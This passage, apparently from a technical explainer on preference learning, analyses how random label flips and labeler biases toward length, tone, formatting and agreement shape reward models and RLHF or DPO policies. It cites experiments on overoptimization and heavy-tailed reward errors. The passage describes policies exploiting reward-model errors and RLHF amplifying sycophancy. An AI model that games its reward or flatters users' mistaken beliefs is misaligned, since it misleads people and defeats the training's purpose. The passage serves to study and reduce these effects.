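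In this example, the error loses 29% of the possible gain however many responses there are to choose from, but choosing from more responses always improves quality. Independent normal errors therefore cannot explain overoptimization, in which true quality falls while the learned reward rises, but a rare, extreme error can. Suppose that one response in 1,000 also contains a glitch, some odd pattern, and that the reward model gives all responses with the glitch the same score, which is higher than the score of any normal response. Responses with the glitch are of average quality.

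| Responses to choose from | Gain with a perfect reward | Gain with a normal error | Gain with a normal error and a rare glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.84 |

The glitch rarely appears among 16 responses, but among 1,000, at least one contains it 63% of the time, and a response with the glitch wins. Quality rises and then falls as selection becomes stronger, and a test on a few hundred responses could easily miss the cause.

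### Overoptimization with and without random flips

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a cheap substitute for human annotators in *AlpacaFarm*. In their first version, GPT-4 labeled pairs of responses with one fixed prompt, and its labels agreed with human judgment about as often as humans agreed with each other (65% against 66%). But with human labels, stronger optimization of the learned reward raised the win rate up to a point and then lowered it, while with GPT-4's labels the win rate kept rising.

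The decline from overoptimization appeared when Dubois and colleagues drew labels from a pool of 13 simulated annotators and flipped 25% of them at random. They then tested the pool and the flips separately, using best-of-n sampling. The flips accounted for most of the effect, and the pool without flips showed no decline. Of the flip rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest at which overoptimization appeared. They describe the flips as unbiased because the underlying preferences stay the same. This is true of the labeler's average behavior, but a reward model fitted to about 10,000 of its labels also learns any chance patterns the flips produced in that sample.

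The steady rise with GPT-4's labels calls for more caution, because GPT-4 also judged the results. If it favored some feature that humans don't value, the policy could have exploited that preference and the win rate would still have gone up. A better comparison of the labels comes from a test in which human judges compared the outputs of policies trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with those of OpenAI's Davinci003. The policy trained on human labels won 55% of comparisons, the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and the one trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43%, about the same as the model before preference training (44%). Consistent labels therefore did better than noisy ones here, though not as well as human labels.

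Overoptimization can also occur without random flips. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found overoptimization in reinforcement learning both with correct labels and with 25% of labels flipped. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the true reward and labeled responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained groups of five smaller reward models on these labels and used them to optimize a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

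Averaging the five models' scores prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling when the labels were correct, even with 12,500 responses to choose from, but not when 25% of the labels were flipped. All five models had learned from the same flipped labels and differed only in their random seeds, so averaging could remove errors peculiar to one model but not errors they shared. Under noise, the models also disagreed with each other much more from the start of reinforcement learning. Two more cautious rules, using the lowest of the five scores or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, avoided overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with and without flipped labels. Both fail if all five models overrate the same response.

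### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to protect a policy from errors in the reward if extreme errors are common enough.

The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0.$$

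The normal distribution is light-tailed. For an example of a heavy tail, suppose a response from the reference policy has a learned reward above $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for $x$ of at least 1. The probability of a reward above 1,000 is then one in a million. A policy that produces responses with rewards that high 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average reward by about 20. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Choosing the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence of up to 1.8 nats, by the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If rewards followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 200 nats.

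Placing the extra probability further out in the tail makes the divergence even smaller. Kwa and colleagues show that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can be barely better than the reference policy, because a tiny divergence allows little improvement. The closed-form solution also fails, because its constant $Z(x)$, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the reference policy, is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at every value of $\beta$.

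This part of the result holds even if the error depends on quality. The corresponding positive result assumes that error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and that quality has no upper limit. Under those assumptions, weakening the KL penalty raises the true quality of the best policy without limit. A separate theorem covers keeping only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, which resembles best-of-n sampling. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, continually raising the threshold eventually yields responses of only average quality.

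Current reward models probably don't have heavy enough tails for this. Kwa and colleagues examined two, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores for sequences of random tokens were ambiguous, but such sequences poorly represent what a policy writes. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, because large errors could be canceled by equally large differences in quality in the opposite direction.

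The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, in which case quality could improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence fixed, as some developers do. The favorable results depend on error and quality being independent, which they say does not seem to hold in practice.

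With random flips, the labels for one pair can show only a limited reward gap, which makes heavy tails less likely. Heavy tails can still arise in two ways. A reward model that memorizes every label, including the wrong ones, can always lower its loss by pushing the scores further apart, so the limit no longer applies. A reward model can also learn an accidental bonus for something countable. For example, a bonus of 0.05 per exclamation mark is negligible in normal text but adds 50 points to a response that contains a thousand of them.

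Other penalties would be safer if the tails are heavy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which more strongly penalizes making a rare response much more likely. It proves that, for a broad class of tails, limiting this divergence also limits the learned reward. An online post on the Goodhart theorem, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, mentions a cap on how much training may raise the odds of any action.

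### When the harm stays small

The best-developed theory of how many flips DPO can absorb is in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*. In its model, the prompts form two clusters in the network's internal representation, and the correct answer is one token for the first cluster and a different token for the second. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly stays near zero as long as

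$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs and $\gamma$ measures how compact the clusters are. The square root falls from 0.083 at 1,000 pairs to 0.011 at 100,000, so with enough data the tolerable flip rate approaches one half. When the clusters are diffuse, the number of pairs must grow at least in proportion to $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$.

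Tests on Llama models are consistent with this. Researchers trained the models to agree or disagree with statements about a given disposition. When a disposition's two groups of statements were farther apart in the model's representation, accuracy held up to higher flip rates. Of the three models, the instruction-tuned one was best at separating the groups and tolerating noise, and the smallest was worst at both. The exact limits will not carry over to open-ended responses, which differ in many more ways than a choice between two tokens. The tests also measure how well a model ranks pairs, and a policy that ranks pairs well can still write responses that exploit an error.

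The guarantee applies early in training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. By then the model has learned mostly what many pairs have in common, and random flips largely cancel. Later passes through the data give it more chance to fit individual labels. Stopping early is therefore a sensible precaution, although these experiments don't establish how many passes are safe for a large model.

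Limiting optimization can also help, but its effect depends on the method. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, best-of-n sampling worked best with about 16 responses, far fewer than the 1,024 the researchers could draw. With 25% flips and a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which noticeably reduced the policy's performance. With either of the cautious ensemble rules, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. Gao and colleagues found that a higher $\beta$ in DPO did not reduce the harm from random flips and sometimes increased it, possibly because flips already shrink the reward gaps, much as a higher $\beta$ would, so raising $\beta$ weakens a signal that is already too weak. More dropout, a standard way to discourage memorization, also made their policies worse. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality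 did not reduce the harm from random flips, because the share of wrong labels is the same among clear pairs as among close ones.

Collecting more labels addresses the cause directly, and labels from an AI labeler are relatively cheap. They are especially useful on responses from the partly trained policy, where the effects of an accidental bonus may already be visible. If the policy has started to write tables for no good reason, new comparisons will include many responses with tables. The new flips are independent of the old ones, so tables will win about half of these comparisons and the bonus will shrink towards zero. This correction works only if the labeler itself has no preference for tables, because otherwise every new round of labels will reinforce the bonus.

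## How does a labeler's bias towards length or tone enter the policy?

The simplest description of a labeler with a directional bias is that it compares responses by their true reward $r^*$ plus a bonus for some feature:

$$s(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + \lambda f(x,y).$$

Here $f$ measures the feature, such as length or warmth of tone, and $\lambda$ is the bonus for one unit of it. This is a simpler version of the earlier judge model, with one feature and no position bias.

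### A bias that more labels confirm

This labeler's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with $s$ in place of $r^*$. A reward model with enough data and capacity therefore recovers $s$, up to a constant for each prompt, and its fit to the labels doesn't reveal the bias. DPO recovers $s$ in the policy's log-probabilities.

More labels make the estimate of the bonus more precise but don't remove the bonus. Take pairs of equally good responses that differ by one unit of length, and let $\lambda = 0.2$. With 100 such pairs, the estimated bonus is about 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, so the bias could be mistaken for chance. With 10,000 pairs, the estimate is still about 0.2, but the standard error is 0.02. An accidental bonus from random flips would shrink towards zero as the number of pairs increased.

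In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove that labels alone are not enough to determine how much of a shared preference is bias. In their model, each annotator has a personal bias towards some attribute of a response. Adding any amount $c$ to the reward for the attribute and subtracting $c$ from every annotator's bias leaves the probability of every judgment unchanged. We can therefore use the labels to estimate how annotators' biases differ, but not the bias they share. With a single AI labeler, there are no differences to estimate, so we cannot separate $\lambda$ from real quality using its labels alone.

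The biases of a varied pool of annotators can partly cancel, which is an advantage over a single AI labeler. In a simulation by Ferrara and colleagues, one of three groups of annotators opposed the other two on an attribute, and an average bias of 1.13 in log-odds appeared in the votes as 0.70. Xia and colleagues point out that adding a few human labels to an AI labeler's doesn't generally correct the bias. If unbiased people supplied a tenth of the labels in the example above, the fitted bonus would fall only from 0.20 to 0.18.

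The fit recovers the sum exactly only if the labeler's log-odds are a difference of two scores. A labeler that uses length only when it can't tell which response is better doesn't meet this condition. Xing shows that, at least when preferences are weak, a Bradley-Terry fit then produces a compromise that depends on which pairs the dataset contains and how often each appears. For such a labeler, a dataset of mostly close pairs would produce a larger length bonus than one of mostly easy pairs.

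### From a 55% preference to much longer answers

Putting $s$ into the closed-form solution for the best policy under a KL penalty gives, for each prompt,

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp(r^*/\beta)\,\exp(\lambda f/\beta).$$

Compared with the policy that correct labels would produce, the bias contributes an extra factor $\exp(\lambda f/\beta)$. Suppose that $f$ is length in standard deviations, that it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 among the reference policy's responses, and that it is independent of true reward. Because of the independence, the factor $\exp(r^*/\beta)$ doesn't affect the distribution of lengths. The density of $f$ under the trained policy is then proportional to

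$$e^{-f^2/2}\, e^{\lambda f/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(f-\lambda/\beta)^2/2}.$$

This is the original bell curve moved to the right by $\lambda/\beta$. If $f$ has some other variance, the shift is $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(f)/\beta$.

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the average response becomes 2 standard deviations longer. If the reference policy's responses average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, the trained policy's average 500, which is longer than 98% of the reference policy's responses. Yet the labeler picks the longer of two equally good responses only $\sigma(0.2) = 55\%$ of the time when their lengths differ by one standard deviation, so someone reading a few dozen labels would be unlikely to notice the bias.

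The shift is so large because the KL penalty for it is smaller than the gain in learned reward. Moving a normal distribution by 2 standard deviations produces a KL divergence of $2^2/2 = 2$ nats, which becomes a penalty of 0.2 after multiplication by $\beta$, while the learned reward rises by 0.4. The true reward doesn't change, since it is independent of length in this example.

Random flips don't cause this shift. Without a bias, equally good responses win equally often whatever their lengths, and reversing a random fifth of the labels doesn't change that. With unlimited labels and a flexible reward model, the fitted reward then depends only on true quality, so optimizing it doesn't change the average length. If the labeler does have a length bias, random flips reduce the shift. At a flip rate of 20%, the labeler's 55% becomes 53%, the bonus falls to 0.12, and the policy moves by 1.2 standard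 deviations. But the flips also shrink the reward for quality, and lowering $\beta$ to compensate would bring back the extra length.

A bias can affect the policy even if it is present in only some of the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a hypothetical case in which stress shifts annotators' preferences by 15 percentage points on a fifth of the labels. The overall preference on an evenly matched pair moves from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the fitted reward gap. At $\beta = 0.1$, this increase multiplies the odds of the favored response by 3.3.

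### How closely training follows the formula

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real training may stop well short. Ferrara and colleagues tested this with a bias of known size. They added a signature to the end of each response and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favored signatures with a woman's first name by about 1.0 in log-odds. The reference policy used women's and men's names about equally often. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum would multiply the odds of a woman's name by roughly $e^{10}$, or 22,000. DPO raised the probability of a woman's name to 96%, or odds of about 27 to 1. In log-odds, the policy moved about a third of the way to the optimum, but a user would see nearly the same result, since almost every response has a woman's name either way.

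The figure of 2 standard deviations for length is therefore better read as a limit than as a forecast. If true reward were also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1, the same formula would predict that quality improves by 10 standard deviations, which is unrealistic. The ratio between the two gains is more reliable. In this example, length rises by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of improvement in quality, however strongly one optimizes. The same ratio holds for best-of-n sampling, where choosing the best of 16 responses raises quality by 1.73 standard deviations and length by 0.35. The harm from a given $\lambda$ thus depends on how much true reward varies between responses. When all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, training can improve quality only slightly, and the bias accounts for most of what changes.

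Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the shift without assuming a normal distribution. For any bounded feature, and in the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(f,\, e^{s/\beta}\big) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(f, s),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant from the closed-form solution, with $s$ as the reward, and the approximation holds when differences in $s$ are small compared with $\beta$. Both covariances are taken over the reference policy's own responses, so a feature that never varies there cannot shift. As *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) puts it, training with a KL penalty reweights responses that the starting model already supports.

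Tone is a simple example, since a response either opens with a compliment or doesn't. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a compliment by 7.4. The share of responses that open with one would rise from 50% to 88%, or from 1% to 7%, depending on the reference policy. The same labeler can therefore have very different effects on two models. Two equally strong biases in the same set of labels can also have different effects. Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO amplified a preference for length much more than an equally strong preference for formatting.

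Shapira and colleagues used sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, to test the direction of the shift. For each prompt that contained a mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts as n grew, and rarer on the others. The test was not circular, because they measured the reward gap on responses from a different model than the one used for best-of-n sampling.

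A labeler that usually picks responses that agree with the user does not necessarily make the policy more agreeable. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 0.4, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 5. The labeler picks the agreeing response 54% of the time, but corrections have a higher average reward (0.5), so training with a strong KL penalty makes them more common. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds determine the direction of the first training step, and a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many slight ones. Training can also make a feature more common when the labeler usually picks responses without it. With a weak KL penalty, rare responses with extreme rewards matter most, and they may have the feature even if typical high-scoring responses do not.

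The formula for length also assumes that each additional unit adds the same bonus. A labeler might instead raise its score for a second paragraph and lower it for a tenth. The shift then depends on how the labeler scores the lengths that the policy produces.

### How a minority of flips turns the reward in a wrong direction

Luo and colleagues describe a case where mostly correct labels still lead the fitted reward away from true preferences. The reward in their linear model is a weighted sum of features, and each pair is a point given by the feature differences between its two responses.

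We can plot each pair of responses as a point, with the difference in quality on the horizontal axis and the difference in length on the vertical axis, scaled so that the points spread evenly in all directions. If people always prefer the higher-quality response, the vertical line through the origin separates the pairs that the first response should win from those it should lose. A second line through the origin, tilted by 36 degrees from the vertical, classifies pairs differently only in the two wedges between the lines, which hold $2 \times 36/360 = 20\%$ of all pairs.

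Suppose the labeler errs on exactly the pairs in which the worse response is so much longer that 0.73 times its extra length outweighs its lower quality. The resulting dataset is identical to one from a labeler that ranks responses by quality plus 0.73 times length, and a linear fit can match all the labels only by adopting those weights. Random flips on 20% of all pairs would instead have shrunk the weights without changing their direction.

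An additive bias produces the wedge without any adversary, because a labeler that always chooses the response with the higher $s$ makes its errors in exactly this region. A labeler with a small bias can still be highly accurate. If length counts a fifth as much as quality, the lines are 11 degrees apart and the labeler is right on 94% of pairs. The labels don't contradict one another, so a training method that looks for labels at odds with the fitted model finds none. Luo and colleagues note that their noise-correcting method stays near the wrong direction if it starts there.

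### When the feature is partly a sign of quality

So far we have assumed that length is irrelevant to true reward, but people often have good reason to prefer a longer answer. Suppose one standard deviation of length is worth 0.1 to them and 0.3 under the labeler's preferences. At $\beta = 0.1$, training on correct labels would make responses 1 standard deviation longer, while training on the labeler's labels makes them 3 standard deviations longer. Removing the length preference entirely would leave length unchanged, which is also wrong. The labels determine only the total of 0.3, not how much of it is bias. Ferrara and colleagues treat the division between quality and bias as a normative choice that can't be settled from the labels, though they suggest that a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased could settle it.

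The value of length also tends to run out. Suppose true reward is highest when a response is 1 standard deviation longer than average and falls by $0.05\,(f-1)^2$ on either side. The labeler adds its bonus of 0.2 per standard deviation, so its own favorite length is 3 standard deviations above average. If length is normally distributed under the reference policy, the optimal policies are:

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Added length, correct labels | Added length, biased labels | Change in true reward, correct labels | Change in true reward, biased labels |
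|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | +0.024 | +0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | +0.063 | +0.063 |
| 0.02 | 0.83 | 2.50 | +0.090 | −0.021 |

With a strong KL penalty, the biased labels give the better policy, because both policies still write shorter responses than people would like and the bias favors longer ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy trained on unbiased labels stops half a standard deviation short of the ideal length, and the policy trained on biased labels overshoots it by the same amount. With a weak penalty, the biased labels leave the policy worse than it was before training. This overoptimization occurs even though the labels contain no random error. A short or cautious training run can therefore make a biased labeler look harmless or even helpful.

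A feature can also correlate with quality without contributing to it. If careful answers tend to be longer, $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(f, r^*)$ is positive, and even correct labels make the policy's responses longer. Longer responses after training therefore don't prove that the labeler was biased.

A real bias is also harder to remove when the trait the labeler favors correlates with the one it is supposed to reward. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a judge that favored shorter answers. Training on pairs matched to within 30 characters removed the direct evidence for brevity, but the model's outputs still became shorter because the colloquial style that the judge was supposed to reward tends to be brief.

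### Fixed datasets and fresh labels

In ordinary offline DPO, the pairs are collected before training begins. They often come from the starting policy because, as Chowdhury and colleagues observe, it is hard to sample pairs from a policy that doesn't exist yet. The labels are then most informative about responses near the starting policy's average. In the length example, only 2.3% of the reference policy's responses are more than 2 standard deviations longer than average, and both responses in a pair are that long about once in 2,000 pairs. Once the policy typically writes responses that long, it depends almost entirely on extrapolation.

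A reward model can exaggerate a labeler's bias when it extrapolates. For the labeler in the table, added length raises the score less as responses get longer. Near the average length, the score rises by about 0.3 per standard deviation of length. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under a reward model that fits a straight line there would add 3 standard deviations of length, while the best policy under the labeler's actual scores would add 1.5. A more flexible reward model could err in either direction, since few labels constrain it at those lengths.

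Online training replaces the fixed dataset with new pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a new pair for DPO. If an AI labeler supplies the judgments, it rates the long responses that the policy has begun to write and can mark them down once they exceed its preferred length. This corrects extrapolation errors, but it moves the policy towards the labeler's preferred length, which in the example is three times as far above average as people's.

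As long as the KL penalty refers to the original model, the optimal shift for a linear bias remains $\lambda/\beta$, or 2 standard deviations, however many rounds of fresh labels are collected. Online training may come closer to this optimum than offline training, since each round supplies informative comparisons between the current policy's responses. The optimal shift grows with each round if developers use each round's policy as the reference for the next. After $T$ full rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(T s/\beta)$, and the average length has shifted by $T\lambda/\beta$, which is 2 standard deviations after the first round, 4 after the second and 8 after the fourth. Four rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.025$, although no single round moves the policy far from where that round started.

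Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) observed a similar gradual drift in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. They started from a model trained on 10,000 labeled pairs and ran further rounds of DPO on new prompts, using responses written by the previous round's policy. GPT-4o then inferred which features of style, tone and content the trained models favored. The mix of features moved progressively away from the initial model's, both when a separate reward model chose the preferred responses and when the policy's own DPO reward did. In the second case the policy is its own labeler, so a preference for length or warmth picked up in one round influences the labels in the next.

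## What happened when models were trained on labels biased by length, format or tone?

Experiments confirm that a slight bias in the labels can become a strong one in the policy, but they differ in how well they isolate the cause. The most informative experiments add or remove a known bias in the labels and compare the resulting policies. Others start from an existing dataset in which longer answers win more often, perhaps partly because they are better. Several train only a reward model, and a policy doesn't always learn its reward model's biases.

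### From slightly longer preferred answers to much longer outputs

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the role of length from the labels through the reward model to the policy, using three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack derives preferences from users' votes on technical answers. RLCD pairs two dialogue responses from a model, one written under a prompt for a better answer and the other under a prompt for a worse one. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO.

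| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favor the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Average tokens after PPO with length-balanced labels | no result | 148 | 82 |

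The skew in the labels was modest, but the correlation between length and reward was strong. Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the improvement in reward came from length by sorting responses into groups of similar length and measuring how far the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain appeared within groups. The size of the skew did not predict how much longer answers became. WebGPT had the smallest skew, yet its answers more than doubled in length. Stack's answers grew least, probably because they were already close to the length limit.

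The researchers also replaced the learned reward with a score based only on how close a response came to a target length. Policies trained on this score beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned reward. The judges were simulated annotators built on language models, which may themselves favor length, but such a bias can't fully explain these results. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, yet these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training for length must therefore have changed something else that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write longer responses.

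Singhal and colleagues came closest to removing the length bias by balancing the labels. They discarded pairs until the longer and shorter responses won equally often at every length difference. On Stack, this eliminated the correlation between length and reward. The new policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. But balancing is evidently not always enough, since on RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62 and the answers still got longer. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right on only 52.6% of test pairs, so the reward model had learned little besides length before balancing. They also found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. They suspect that a small set of easy, length-biased examples has a disproportionate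 influence.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found similar growth in length under DPO. In Anthropic's HH dialogues, preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO on these labels, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Answers were longer at lower values of $\beta$, as the formula for the feature shift predicts.

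As a control, Park and colleagues added a length term to the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[u_\theta(y_w) - u_\theta(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. When the preferred response is longer, the new term already accounts for part of the preference, and the policy needs to learn only the rest. Answers then stayed much closer to their original length. A policy with the length term and a weak KL penalty wrote answers about as long as those of a policy with a strong KL penalty and no length term, but its win rate was up to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR. This fits the theory, because a strong KL penalty holds back quality along with length. The right value of $\alpha$ depends on the data, however. In the experiments of *BA-DPO*, a published value of 0.02 made the policy collapse on MultiPref, a dataset with human labels, so the researchers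 used 0.005 instead.

To find the source of the extra length, Park and colleagues also examined the reward that DPO learns implicitly. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers from the trained policy. The problem thus came mostly from extrapolating to lengths that the labels hardly cover, and a check on pairs from the dataset would have missed it. Within the first tenth of a pass through the HH data, answers were already almost twice as long as before training, and the win rate never rose above the level it had reached by then.

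Using several reward models does not necessarily help. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) optimized the average score of reward models that differed from pretraining onwards, which made them more varied than the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. On TL;DR, the preferred summaries were again only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but reinforcement learning doubled both the length of the policy's summaries and the length of the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. Averaging again could not remove a preference that all the reward models shared.

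None of the labels in these experiments came from an AI judge that compared two responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used DPO to train one model on preferences from GPT-4o and another on preferences from a simple rule that always favors the larger model's response. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average. The paper attributes the difference to GPT-4o's bias toward longer responses, which is plausible, although the two sets of labels probably differed in other ways too.

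### Does DPO lengthen responses by itself?

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that biased labels are only part of the cause. The reward in DPO is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\,u_\theta(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})},$$

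where $y^t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y^{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A response of 300 tokens then gains 3 and a response of 100 tokens gains 1, although neither has improved more than the other. According to Lu and colleagues, DPO therefore overestimates the reward gap when the preferred response is longer and underestimates it when the preferred response is shorter. Pairs with a longer preferred response would also contribute more to each update, since more tokens take part in it.

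The theory of DPO limits this argument. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, but the best policy under the closed-form solution depends only on the reward, not on the number of tokens. Any length dependence must therefore come from the way training approaches the optimum. DPO also gives less weight to a pair as its reward gap grows, so an overestimated gap reduces that pair's influence. The argument holds only if the effect of the additional tokens outweighs this reduction.

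To test the idea, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with labels from GPT-4. In one subset the preferred response was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each subset with ordinary DPO and with their own method, SamPO, which randomly draws the same number of tokens from both responses in a pair and adds up the scores of only those tokens.

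The starting model averaged 49.7 points on five benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction-following, knowledge and similar skills. Training it with DPO on the subset with longer preferred responses raised the average to 51.0, while training on the subset with shorter preferred responses lowered it to 40.6. With SamPO, the average was 50.8 after training on the longer subset and 49.7 after training on the shorter one. On the instruction-following test, the model trained on shorter preferred responses scored 6 points with DPO and 34 with SamPO.

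Only the loss changes when DPO and SamPO are compared on the same subset, and this comparison shows that the treatment of token counts can matter a great deal when every preferred response is shorter. Comparing the two subsets would prove little, since prompts on which the shorter answer wins probably differ in other ways. Both comparisons use benchmark scores, which don't show how much of the usual growth in length comes from the loss.

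The results on output length are mixed. On the full UltraFeedback dataset, DPO lengthened the 13-billion-parameter model's answers from 262 to 372 tokens, and SamPO lengthened them to 339, so about 70% of the increase remained. A variant that averages over tokens instead of sampling them produced answers of 283 tokens. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary DPO on the same labels hardly changed the length (421 tokens before and 422 after). With Pythia, SamPO's answers were much shorter than DPO's on HH (113 tokens against 250) but longer on TL;DR (70 against 54). DPO's loss probably contributes to length in some settings, but the size of its contribution seems to vary with the starting model and the data. Training ordinary DPO on length-balanced labels would be a more direct test, since any remaining growth could not come from a simple skew towards longer responses.

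### A few hundred pairs with bold text or lists

AI judges also respond to formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected responses with a formatting pattern, such as bold text, removed the pattern, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the two versions. With ties counted as half, the judge chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87% and the one with lists 76%. The labels in UltraFeedback also come from GPT-4 but favor formatting less. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately for that dataset, instead of giving one overall verdict.

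They then added a known bias to the training data. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, deleted those with bold text or lists, and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. For the other reward models, they added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had bold text or a list and the rejected response was the same text without that formatting. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in this formatting.

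| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs and 0.14% is about 100. So few pairs are enough because the bonus for a feature depends on the pairs whose responses differ in that feature. After the deletions, the model could learn about lists only from the added pairs, all of which favored lists. Adding 100 pairs should have a much smaller effect in an ordinary dataset, where many pairs have a list on only one side and the list often loses. The experiment is therefore most relevant to rare features, such as bold text, which occurs in only about 3% of UltraFeedback responses. An AI labeler that consistently favors a rare feature could create a strong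 bias with too few errors to noticeably affect its overall accuracy.

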